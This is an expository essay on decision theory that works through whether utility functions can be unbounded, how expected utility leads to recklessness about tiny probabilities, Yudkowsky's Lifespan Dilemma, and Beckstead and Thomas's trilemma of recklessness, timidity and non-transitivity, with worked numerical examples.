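# Unbounded utility and tiny chances of huge outcomes: the argument and the replies to it

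## What it means for a utility function to be unbounded

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest sum. If utility has no upper limit, then for any good the agent could have for certain, and any probability above zero, such as one in a trillion, there is some prize so good that the agent would give up the certain good for that chance of winning it. This is true even if losing means a catastrophe, because a bigger prize makes up for that too. Many philosophers conclude that utility must have a limit or that the rule is wrong. Others hold that the agent is right to gamble and that this only looks absurd.

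*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) includes a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal the toss of a biased coin. Heads will create an enormous number of happy planets, while tails will bring fifty years of excruciating pain to everyone on Earth, after which Satan will return with the same offer. Pascal's utility rises without limit as people live more happy days. When Satan admits that the chance of ever getting heads is far lower than he first suggested, he adds more planets, which delights Pascal, but the coin lands on tails.

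### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists call an option with uncertain results a lottery: a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. (Some authors write "prospect" or "gamble".) A utility function u assigns a real number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a lottery L has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

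The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The theory therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes.

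We can use lotteries to measure the gaps in utility between outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We adjust the odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until this person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore has utility 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and utility 4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Both scales describe the same preferences.

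### The four axioms

None of this explains why anyone should rank lotteries by expected utility. An old defence is that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain per round is very likely to be close to the expected utility of a single round. But people choose a career or a spouse only once or twice, and the defence is weakest when probabilities are tiny. Even if Satan repeats his offer to Pascal and his descendants 20 million times, they will almost certainly never see heads. Kosonen observes that refusing is the policy most likely to turn out best over that long run.

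The more influential defence goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived the rule from conditions on preferences. The usual modern statement has four conditions.

The first axiom is completeness, which means that of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second is transitivity, which means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. The usual argument for transitivity is that a trader could lead someone with circular preferences from C to A to B and back to C, charging a fee each time around.

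Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is. The same must hold if the coin is biased. The rationale is that the two tosses differ only in whether they offer A or B, so only her preference between A and B should matter. Independence is the most disputed of the four, largely because of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate it without embarrassment.

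Continuity rules out preferences on which any chance at all of some outcome settles the choice. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be better than B if A is likely enough, and some other gamble between them must be worse than B if C is likely enough. Let A be a gain of ten dollars, B no change, and C death. Many people protest that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

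Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The only changes one can make to that function without changing the ranking of lotteries are to multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and to add the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes can alter the zero point and the size of the unit, which are matters of convention, but they preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

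So "twice as much utility" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit. The examples below assign zero to the baseline outcome, in which the agent gains and loses nothing. Whether utility has an upper limit does not depend on any such choice. If no outcome has a utility above M, then after multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding b, no outcome has a utility above aM + b. Whether there is a limit is therefore a fact about the agent's preferences.

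### Amount, value and utility

Much confusion about limits comes from failing to distinguish three quantities. The first is an amount of some good, such as dollars, years of happy life, or people saved from drowning. The second is the value of that amount, meaning how good it is to have it. The third is utility in the sense just defined, the number used to predict how the agent ranks lotteries.

The value of money to a person need not grow in proportion to the amount. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats and an even chance of nothing. A rich man might be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for this ticket, while a pauper would not be. Bernoulli's explanation was that each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

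The difference between value and utility is harder to see. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare saving 10 lives for certain with an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Someone might believe that all lives are equally valuable, so that the value of a rescue is proportional to the number of people saved, and still prefer saving 10 for certain. On the standard theory, each additional unit of value adds less to this person's utility, even though each additional life adds the same value. If these additions to utility shrink fast enough, her utility can have an upper limit although value has none.

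That combination requires facts about how much better one outcome is than another that don't depend on facts about lotteries, and not everyone thinks there are such facts. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness, whereas decision theorists now mostly treat it as a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a long disagreement over whether the numbers correspond to any real quantity or are only a convenient way to represent preferences. The philosopher John Broome regards the question "how much better?" as ambiguous at best until the ranking of lotteries gives it a meaning. On his view, value cannot be unbounded while utility is bounded, or the reverse.

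### With and without a ceiling

A utility function is bounded above if some number is greater than the utility of every possible outcome, and bounded below if some number is less than the utility of every possible outcome. It is unbounded above if, for every number, there is an outcome with a higher utility, and unbounded below if, for every number, there is an outcome with a lower one. If the baseline is set at zero, being unbounded above means that for any good outcome and any multiple, whether a thousand or a googol, there is another outcome more than that many times as good.

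A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility, just as there is no largest whole number even though every whole number is finite. Pascal's original wager involved an infinite prize, eternal life with God. Such a prize conflicts with continuity, because if A is infinitely good, every mixture of A and C is better than B, however small the chance of A, whereas continuity requires some mixture to be worse than B. The argument about tiny chances requires only finite prizes, with no upper limit on how good they can be.

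A utility function can have diminishing marginal utility and still be unbounded. We can compare two functions of x, the number of lives saved. One is the natural logarithm, u(x) = ln(1 + x). The other is u(x) = x/(x + k), where k is a positive constant that sets how soon the curve flattens. Here k is 100.

| Lives saved (x) | ln(1 + x) | x/(x + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.0909 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.5 |
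| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9901 |
| 1 million | 13.82 | 0.9999 |
| 1 trillion | 27.63 | 0.9999999999 |

Both functions always rise, and on both each further life adds less than the last, roughly 1/(1 + x) on the first and k/(x + k)² on the second. But the logarithm gains about 2.3 every time the number of lives grows tenfold, and the number can always grow tenfold again, so the function has no upper limit. Reaching a utility of N requires saving eᴺ − 1 lives. When N is 100, that is about 27 million trillion trillion trillion lives, which is still a finite number. The second function approaches 1 but never reaches it. After 9,900 lives it stands at 0.99, and all the lives anyone could save beyond that point would add less than 0.01 in total. Whether a function like these is bounded depends on whether its increments shrink fast enough to keep their sum below some limit.

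Whether a utility function has a ceiling is also independent of whether it has a floor. An example is u(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, where positive x is a gain and negative x is a loss. A gain of 10 units has a utility just under the ceiling of 1, while a loss of 10 units has a utility of about −22,000, and utility falls without limit as losses grow. To have a floor, the curve would have to flatten for losses too, so that each further misfortune counted for less than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor especially hard to believe, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as their number grows.

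The four axioms do not settle whether utility has a ceiling if lotteries have only finitely many outcomes. Any utility function, bounded or unbounded, gives each such lottery a finite expected utility, and an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Kosonen notes that standard versions of the axioms do require utility to be bounded, but her proof uses lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The most famous of these is the St Petersburg gamble, which has an infinite expected payoff.

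### Why anyone would want utility without a limit

The main reason to think that utility is unbounded comes from ethics. Suppose a rescuer has already saved a million people and can save one more. It is natural to think that this last person's life matters as much as the first one's did. If so, saving n people is n times as good as saving one, and the value exceeds any given number when n is large enough. Utilitarianism, the view that outcomes are better the more well-being they contain, implies this, since it makes an improvement to n lives n times as good as the same improvement to one. Total utilitarians extend the reasoning to the creation of new happy lives. People who aren't utilitarians can also accept that value is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can give extra weight to the badly off, or care about equality as well as welfare, without putting any limit on how good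 things can get.

These claims about value imply unbounded utility only if we also assume that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. On that assumption, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people is exactly as good as saving 100 for certain. Someone who is risk-averse about value itself can reject the assumption and keep a bounded utility function, while still agreeing that every life counts equally.

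The case for unbounded utility is weaker for goods that a single person enjoys. Perhaps a person's thousandth year of happy life would add less value than the fiftieth, and the millionth almost none. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for the classic statement of this view, though they doubt it. A ceiling or floor on value is harder to defend when the happy lives or headaches belong to different people, because it would mean that one more person's headache matters less when many other people already have one.

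A very high limit on utility also does little to stop an agent from favoring tiny chances of huge outcomes. Suppose saving one life has a utility of 1, each further life adds at most 1, and the limit is a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome close to the limit, with nothing gained otherwise, then has an expected utility of nearly 1,000, so the agent will choose it over saving 900 people for certain. Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal, whose utility did not strictly have to be unbounded for Satan's purposes.

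## Why a large enough prize outweighs any chance of loss

Suppose an agent can have some outcome c for certain. The alternative is a gamble that yields a prize g with probability p, and otherwise a worse outcome b. The losing outcome can be as bad as we like, provided that its utility is a finite number. The expected utility of the gamble is p × u(g) + (1 − p) × u(b), and the agent prefers the gamble if this is greater than u(c). Solving for the prize gives

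u(g) > [u(c) − (1 − p)u(b)] / p.

The right-hand side does not depend on the prize, so fixing c, b and p makes it a single finite number. If utility is unbounded above, some outcome has a utility greater than that number, and the agent will give up c for a chance p of that outcome. This holds for any p above zero and any b, however terrible, because a smaller p or a worse b makes the number larger but still finite.

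Subtracting u(b) from both sides gives a version that is easier to read:

u(g) − u(b) > [u(c) − u(b)] / p.

For the gamble to have higher expected utility than the certain outcome, the utility gap between the prize and the losing outcome must be more than 1/p times the gap between the certain outcome and the losing outcome, where p is the chance of winning. If that chance is one in a million, the first gap must be more than a million times the second.

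In the simplest case, losing the gamble means gaining nothing. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen describes a Charity A that saves one life for certain and a Charity B that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. If utility is proportional to lives saved, a 1 percent chance of saving more than 100 people is better than saving one for certain, so B is better than A. Charity C has a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000 people, when anything over 1,000 would be enough to beat A. The series continues to Charity Z, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Someone who donates to Z instead of A lets one person die and will almost certainly save no one, yet Z saves ten lives in expectation, as many as B and C.

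### A 99.999 percent chance of catastrophe

We can make losing far worse than saving nobody. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. One costs 1,000 lives for certain. The other has a 99.999 percent chance of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, and a 0.001 percent chance of adding G happy lives. Let utility be linear in lives, so that each life gained adds 1 and each life lost subtracts 1. Then u(c) is −1,000, u(b) is −8 billion, p is 0.00001, and the threshold is

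[−1,000 + 0.99999 × 8,000,000,000] / 0.00001 = 799,991,900,000,000.

The gamble is better if G is more than about 8 × 10¹⁴, or 800 trillion lives. That is 100,000 times the number of people who would probably die, because losing is about 100,000 times as likely as winning.

The certain option hardly affects this figure. If the first policy caused no deaths, the threshold would rise by only 100 million. If it saved a billion people, the threshold would be about 900 trillion. The example assumes that a new happy life makes up for the loss of an existing one, which many people would reject. But someone who thinks a new life makes up for only a thousandth of a death can multiply G by 1,000, and the argument still works.

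Diminishing marginal utility makes the necessary prize larger but still finite. Suppose losses still count in full, while gaining x lives has a utility of only ln(1 + x). The utility of the prize must still exceed 8 × 10¹⁴, so G must be more than about e raised to the power 8 × 10¹⁴, a number with about 347 trillion digits. The table compares these two functions with a square root and with a function that has a ceiling.

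| Utility of gaining x lives | Upper limit | Lives the prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| x | None | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| √x | None | 6.4 × 10²⁹ |
| ln(1 + x) | None | A number with 347 trillion digits |
| 10¹²x/(x + 10¹²) | 1 trillion | No prize is large enough |

In the last row, each of the first few lives gained adds about 1, as in the linear case, but the total never reaches 1 trillion. A government with this utility function refuses the gamble however large the prize, and would do so at any chance of winning below about 0.8 percent. Above that chance, a large enough prize can make up for the likely deaths.

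### Recklessness and unbounded utility

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any guaranteed finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y large enough that the theory ranks a gamble with probability p of y, and the baseline otherwise, above x. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) calls nearly the same property "fanaticism". An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when her utility is unbounded above, and the proof is short.

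Suppose utility is unbounded above. Then for any payoff x and any nonzero probability p, some payoff y has more than 1/p times the utility of x. A chance p of getting y has an expected utility of p × u(y), which is more than u(x), so an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers that chance to getting x for certain.

Suppose instead that the agent is reckless. Take any payoff x with positive utility and any whole number n. Because she is reckless at probability 1/n, some payoff y has u(y)/n greater than u(x), so u(y) is more than n times u(x). Since n can be as large as we like, utility has no upper limit.

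An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility therefore cannot avoid recklessness. If there is even one payoff that she would not give up for a particular non-zero probability of winning a prize, however large the prize, then her utility function is bounded above, whether or not she thinks it is.

A reckless agent would also risk a payoff that is already enormous. Kosonen calls any finitely good outcome Utopia and a still better one Mega Utopia. A reckless agent who could have Utopia for certain would give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of Mega Utopia, provided Mega Utopia is good enough. Similarly, if the government with linear utility gambled and gained 10¹⁵ lives, it would then stake them all on a 0.001 percent chance of slightly more than 10²⁰.

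### Why continuity gives no protection

Under the continuity axiom, no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, settles a choice, so the axiom might seem to rule out recklessness. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives the example of a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation. The operation will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death, which she considers worse than living out her remaining weeks. Continuity implies that if the operation's chance of success is low enough, she prefers to do nothing.

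But this holds for one fixed prize, a long and happy life. The difference between continuity and recklessness lies in whether we fix the prize or the probability first:

- **Continuity:** for every prize g, there is a probability p so small that the agent prefers c to the gamble.
- **Recklessness:** for every probability p, there is a prize g so good that the agent prefers the gamble to c.

Both hold for an agent whose utility is unbounded but finite for every outcome. If the government with linear utility is offered a prize of 10²⁰ lives, any chance of winning below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ is too small. But at a chance of 10⁻¹², well below that limit, a prize of 10²² lives is enough. If we lower the chance again, a larger prize will make up for it. To turn down all such gambles once the chance is low enough, the government would need a single chance that is too small for every prize, and it has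 one only if its utility has a ceiling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* argues that the continuity axiom forces utility to be bounded, because a prize of infinite utility would violate it. But this argument rules out only infinite prizes, and the prizes that tempt a reckless agent are all finite.

### The argument as a reductio

This mathematical result becomes an argument against unbounded utility when someone adds that the result is unacceptable. The economist Robert Aumann did this in a short note, *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977). As Lehmann summarises the argument, if utility were unbounded, then for any probability of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that a lottery between that prize and death would be better than a long and happy life. Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utility should be bounded.

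Eliezer Yudkowsky reports a similar argument in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory. Dai argued that someone with unbounded utility for years of life would trade an 80 percent chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion levels high, with a 3 at every level. If dying soon has a utility of zero, the trade is worth making once the longer life has more than 0.8 × 3^^^3 times the utility of the shorter one.

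Dai's agent begins with a one-in-five chance of an early death, so we cannot dismiss the reaction to his example as a mere preference for certainty. Yudkowsky accepted Dai's derivation and used it to construct the Lifespan Dilemma, in which a series of small trades leads to the same result.

An argument of this kind is a reductio ad absurdum. Its assumptions together lead to something unacceptable, so we reject one of them.

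1. One lottery is better than another exactly when it has a higher expected utility.
2. Every outcome has a finite utility.
3. Utility is unbounded above.
4. So for any certain outcome c, any worse outcome b and any probability p above zero, there is a prize g such that a chance p of g, and otherwise b, is better than c.
5. But for some c, b and p, no prize would make the gamble better than c.
6. So at least one of premises 1, 2 and 3 is false.

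Line 4 follows from premises 1 to 3, so a critic must deny premise 1, 2, 3 or 5. Aumann and Dai both take the argument to refute premise 3.

People who think we should ignore very small probabilities deny premise 1. Replacing expected utility with a rule that is merely more cautious still leads to the conclusion. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, for instance, applies a risk function r to the probability of winning, then multiplies the result by the prize's utility. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance p of getting y then counts for r(p) × u(y), which still grows without limit as y gets better. One risk function Buchak discusses, r(p) = p², turns a chance of 0.00001 into a weight of 0.0000000001, so the government with linear utility needs a prize of about 8 × 10¹⁹ lives instead of 8 × 10¹⁴. A new rule avoids the conclusion only if it gives small enough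 probabilities no weight, or just enough to break ties.

Lehmann shows what happens if we drop premise 2, which looks harmless. Suppose a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better. Then no one would give it up for any prize, and Aumann's argument fails. But the patient considering an operation would give up her remaining weeks for any chance of success, even one in a trillion. Lehmann does not think we can call her irrational, but she is still giving up something certain for a tiny chance of something much better, which is the behaviour that made unbounded utility look absurd.

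Wilkinson denies premise 5. He compares a donation that saves one life with a donation to speculative research that has a greater expected value. He defends the view that the research is the better option, though he acknowledges that many people find this counterintuitive.

One can also accept line 4 and still refuse the gamble. Line 4 is about which lottery is better, and Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that people should always choose the better one, though they think people often should. Other definitions of fanaticism are about choice itself. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, a theory counts as fanatical only if it rationally requires the agent to choose the long shot.

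### A repugnant preference, not a contradiction

Premises 1 to 3 are consistent with one another. An agent whose utility equals the number of lives saved satisfies all three, as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about the St Petersburg game, in which the expected payoff is infinite although the player will almost certainly win very little. Nobody derives a formal contradiction from the advice to pay any finite fee for a single game, but it seems absurd to pay millions. (Real contradictions do appear when we combine unbounded utility with plausible principles about gambles that have infinitely many outcomes.)

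The complaint against the agent is therefore that her preferences are repugnant or foolish. This complaint is only as strong as our confidence in premise 5. One reason for caution is that the premise covers every possible prize, including prizes far larger than anyone can imagine. When people try to picture 800 trillion happy lives, and then a number of happy lives that is 347 trillion digits long, they probably picture much the same thing. If so, their unease about the second gamble is weak evidence that its prize is too small to justify taking it.

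The government example also combines two objections to the gamble: that the prize is not worth the risk, and that it is wrong to impose a 99.999 percent chance of death on people who have not agreed to it. Only the first is an objection to unbounded utility. The examples that Aumann and Dai use avoid this problem because a single person gambles with her own life. But they have another weakness, because a reader could accept a limit on the value of her own future years while denying that there is any limit on the value of saving other people.

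### A gamble with ordinary probabilities

Gambles that don't involve tiny probabilities can provoke a similar reaction. Suppose that humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of producing 10¹⁰² such people and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. If utility is linear in the number of lives, the gamble is ten times as good as the certain option, because its expected number of lives is 10¹⁰¹. Most people would probably refuse it, and they could not explain their refusal by calling a 10 percent chance too small to matter.

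A defender of linear utility might reply that extinction is bad in itself, beyond the absence of happy lives. But if that extra badness is finite, we can make both populations larger, keeping one a hundred times the other, until the difference in lives outweighs it. A more promising reply is that people react to the exponents, 100 and 102, which look so close that it is easy to forget the second civilisation contains a hundred times as many people. Someone who kept this in mind might be more willing to gamble, though a 90 percent chance of losing everything would still deter many people.

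This example is an objection to linear utility, but it doesn't apply to some other unbounded functions. If the utility of x lives is ln(1 + x), the guaranteed civilisation has a utility of about 230 and the gamble has an expected utility of only about 23, so an agent with this function refuses the gamble. But she prefers it once the prize passes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people, which has ten times the utility of 10¹⁰⁰. If the chance of winning falls from 10 percent to 0.001 percent, she needs a prize of more than 10 to the power of 10 million people, and for that she will accept a 99.999 percent chance of extinction.

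## How a chain of small trades leads to the same result

The argument so far depends on the rule of maximizing expected utility, so a critic can escape it by rejecting that rule. But a second argument reaches the same conclusion without any rule for weighing utilities by probabilities. It starts with an agent who is certain or likely to get something good. She is offered a slightly smaller chance of something much better in exchange, accepts, and then receives another offer of the same kind. If she accepts every offer, she ends up with only a tiny chance of an unimaginably good outcome.

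### The Lifespan Dilemma

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, published in 2009, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine having a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour and an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros. For one penny, a tempter will lengthen the life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years, but he will also multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80 percent to 79.99992 percent. He then keeps repeating the offer for free. Each trade turns a lifespan of N years into one of 10ᴺ years.

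After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of survival is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the promised lifespan is an exponential tower of 2,302,360,800 tens. The tempter then offers to restore the original 80 percent gamble for another penny. Most people would gladly pay, which would leave them where they began but two pennies poorer. This is the money pump from the usual argument for transitive preferences, except that the cycle takes billions of trades.

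Yudkowsky makes the lifespan grow so fast to deal with diminishing marginal utility. Even if utility is only the base-10 logarithm of the lifespan, the first trade raises it from ten billion to a number with ten billion zeros. Some unbounded utility functions grow even more slowly than the logarithm. If an agent's utility is the height of the tower of tens, each trade adds only 1, so she accepts about a million trades and stops when her chance of survival is about 29 percent. But she would continue if the tempter doubled the height of the tower each time. Yudkowsky's tempter does something similar by moving on to faster-growing functions and smaller cuts in probability. Someone who accepted the earlier trades but refuses these turns down better trades than the ones she took.

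### The devil at the deathbed

Beckstead and Thomas tell a version with smaller numbers. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on for 50,000 trades.

| Trades accepted | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
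|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 | 4.5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁵ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹ ⁹⁷⁸ |

The last ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but the trades can attract someone who never calculates an expectation and simply thinks that a life ten times as long is worth losing a thousandth of the chance of getting it. The loss also shrinks in absolute terms. After 10,000 trades, the next one lowers the chance of survival by less than one in 20 million.

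Someone might doubt that a person has reason to want such a long life, so Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, replaces years of life with lives saved. Each further ticket multiplies the number of people saved by ten and very slightly lowers the probability of saving them. Francis finds it clear that taking another ticket is morally better, however many one already holds.

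### The trilemma and its proof

The exact numbers in these stories do not matter. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of which lotteries are better than others has at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness:** as before, a large enough prize can make any chance above zero better than any certain payoff.
- **Timidity:** sometimes a slight fall in the probability of a payoff cannot be made up for by any increase in its size.
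- **Non-transitivity:** for some lotteries A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To make "slight" exact, they introduce a standard of closeness, which specifies which positive probabilities count as close together. The standard can be as strict as we like, provided that q is close to p whenever p is close to q, and that every positive probability has some interval around it in which all the numbers are close to it. A theory is timid if, for every such standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p and q, with p the larger, such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff y, however large.

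The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then on some standard of closeness, a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability.
2. Take any certain payoff x and any probability p above zero. Choose a finite sequence of probabilities that starts at 1 and falls to p, with each one close to the one before. Call them 1, p₁, p₂ and so on down to pₙ, which equals p.
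3. By step 1, there is a payoff x₁ such that a chance p₁ of x₁ is better than x for certain. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a chance p₂ of x₂ is better than a chance p₁ of x₁. Continuing in this way gives a payoff xₙ with probability p.
4. If "better than" is transitive, a chance p of xₙ is better than x for certain.
5. Since x and p could be anything, the theory is reckless.

The second step assumes that finitely many slight decreases can reach any positive probability. This holds if each decrease cuts the current probability by 0.1 percent, since 27,618 of them bring a certainty below one in a trillion. But if the decreases keep shrinking, with the first lowering the probability by 1/4, the next by 1/8, the next by 1/16, and so on, the probability gets ever closer to 1/2 without reaching it.

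Beckstead and Thomas answer that a chain of trades can always get past such a barrier. The number 1/2 has an interval of close probabilities around it, and the sequence enters this interval after finitely many steps. From there, one slight decrease leads to exactly 1/2 and another leads below it. The same reasoning works at any other barrier above zero. The closed interval from p to 1 is compact, so finitely many of these small intervals cover it.

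The proof uses only one of the four axioms behind expected utility, transitivity. It therefore applies to people who violate independence or who think that some lotteries cannot be compared.

### Which trade to refuse

A person who rejects the devil's last ticket must either give up transitivity or hold that at least one of the 50,000 trades is no improvement. Yudkowsky's tempter likewise tells his victim to refuse some particular step. Agents with different utility functions refuse at different points, and some refusals are much easier to defend than others.

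Suppose the dying person's utility for x years is x/(x + 100), which has a ceiling of 1. After accepting five trades, she has a 99.5 percent chance of living 100,000 years. She would refuse the sixth trade whatever the prize, because 100,000 years has a utility of 0.999001, while even a prize at the ceiling would be worth only 0.999 after the cut in probability. So she must prefer a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years to a 99.4 percent chance of any finite lifespan. A constant larger than 100 would delay the refusal, but she would still refuse some later trade.

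If her utility is ln(1 + x), which has no ceiling, she accepts 999 trades and refuses the next. She refuses only because ten times as many years is too small a reward at that point, and she would accept a hundred times as many. Her refusal is therefore not a case of timidity, since she will keep trading, however low the probability gets, if the devil keeps raising the multiple.

An agent who uses Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² and values years in proportion to their number still accepts every trade, because each trade reduces the weight on survival by only about 0.2 percent.

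A critic can answer the one-step argument by rejecting expected utility without saying what should replace it. To answer the chain argument, the critic must also accept that the replacement is either timid or non-transitive.

### Giving up transitivity

In *Rethinking the Good*, the philosopher Larry Temkin (2014) describes a similar chain made of pains. He has asked thousands of people whether it is better to suffer a pain for some time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He has also asked them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that more than 95 percent prefer the shorter pain in the first case and the extra mosquito bite in the second. But a chain of pains, each slightly milder and much longer than the one before, leads from the torture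 to the extra bite, so the two answers are inconsistent if "better than" is transitive.

Temkin explains that transitivity could fail if the considerations that matter depend on which outcomes we are comparing. If each outcome instead has a degree of goodness that depends only on what it contains, "better than" is transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. In the devil's case, the length of life might matter most when we compare tickets with chances of 0.999 and 0.998, while the chance of surviving might matter most when we compare a guaranteed year with the last ticket. Each trade could then be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

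This would be hard to accept. Someone choosing among seven cars might compare two, discard the worse one, and compare the better one with the next, reaching a choice after six comparisons. Temkin points out that this method works only if no discarded car could be better than the final choice. The problem would be worse with the devil's tickets. If he laid them all on the table, with each better than the one before and the first better than the last, every ticket would be worse than some other, so there would be no best one to choose.

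Temkin once concluded that transitivity fails. He now says only that several compelling premises cannot all be true, and he is unwilling to give up any of them. Wilkinson keeps transitivity because, he says, the best arguments against it assume several distinct kinds of moral value, while his lotteries involve only one. This reply is not conclusive, because the size of a payoff and its probability might conflict in much the same way as two kinds of value.

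A stronger reply is that we can rebuild the chain without transitivity. We compare every ticket with the certain year instead of with the ticket before it. Suppose that whenever a ticket is better than the certain year, another ticket with a slightly lower chance of a sufficiently longer life is also better than the certain year. Since the devil's first ticket is better than the certain year, so is some second ticket, some third ticket, and so on down to any positive probability. A person who thinks that a longer life can make up for each slight fall in probability would find it hard to reject this principle. Accepting it leads her to recklessness even if she gives up transitivity.

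### Calling the refused trade vague

These chains resemble the ancient sorites paradox. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, the first is 2.5 metres tall, and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the one before. If a millimetre can never make the difference between tall and not tall, the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall. The usual explanation is that "tall" is vague. Perhaps "better" is vague too, and there is no fact about which of the devil's trades a person should refuse.

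*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) argues that this diagnosis is correct for at least some arguments of the kind Temkin uses. Thomas defines one pleasure as "outdoing" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. If we make an ecstatic pleasure very slightly less intense and twice as long, the result seems to outdo the original. But many such steps lead to the absurd claim that a barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one. The fault clearly lies in the vagueness of "ecstatic", since some step must go from an ecstatic pleasure to one that is not.

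Thomas uses supervaluationism to show how vagueness blocks the argument. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. It is therefore true that some intensity is the last ecstatic one, because this holds wherever we draw the line, but it is not true of any particular intensity, because we could draw the line elsewhere. Someone who refuses the devil's last ticket could likewise say that one of the trades is no improvement, while denying that any particular trade is determinately the one.

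This is a good answer to the demand to name a trade, and it explains why each trade looks acceptable on its own. But it does not add a fourth option to the trilemma. However we make "better" precise, if it is transitive and not reckless, it is timid. According to supervaluationism, it is then true that "better" is timid, and the only vague matter is where in the chain we refuse a trade. The vagueness must also come from how we weigh length of life against probability because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, probability itself has a precise structure, with no natural boundary between high and low.

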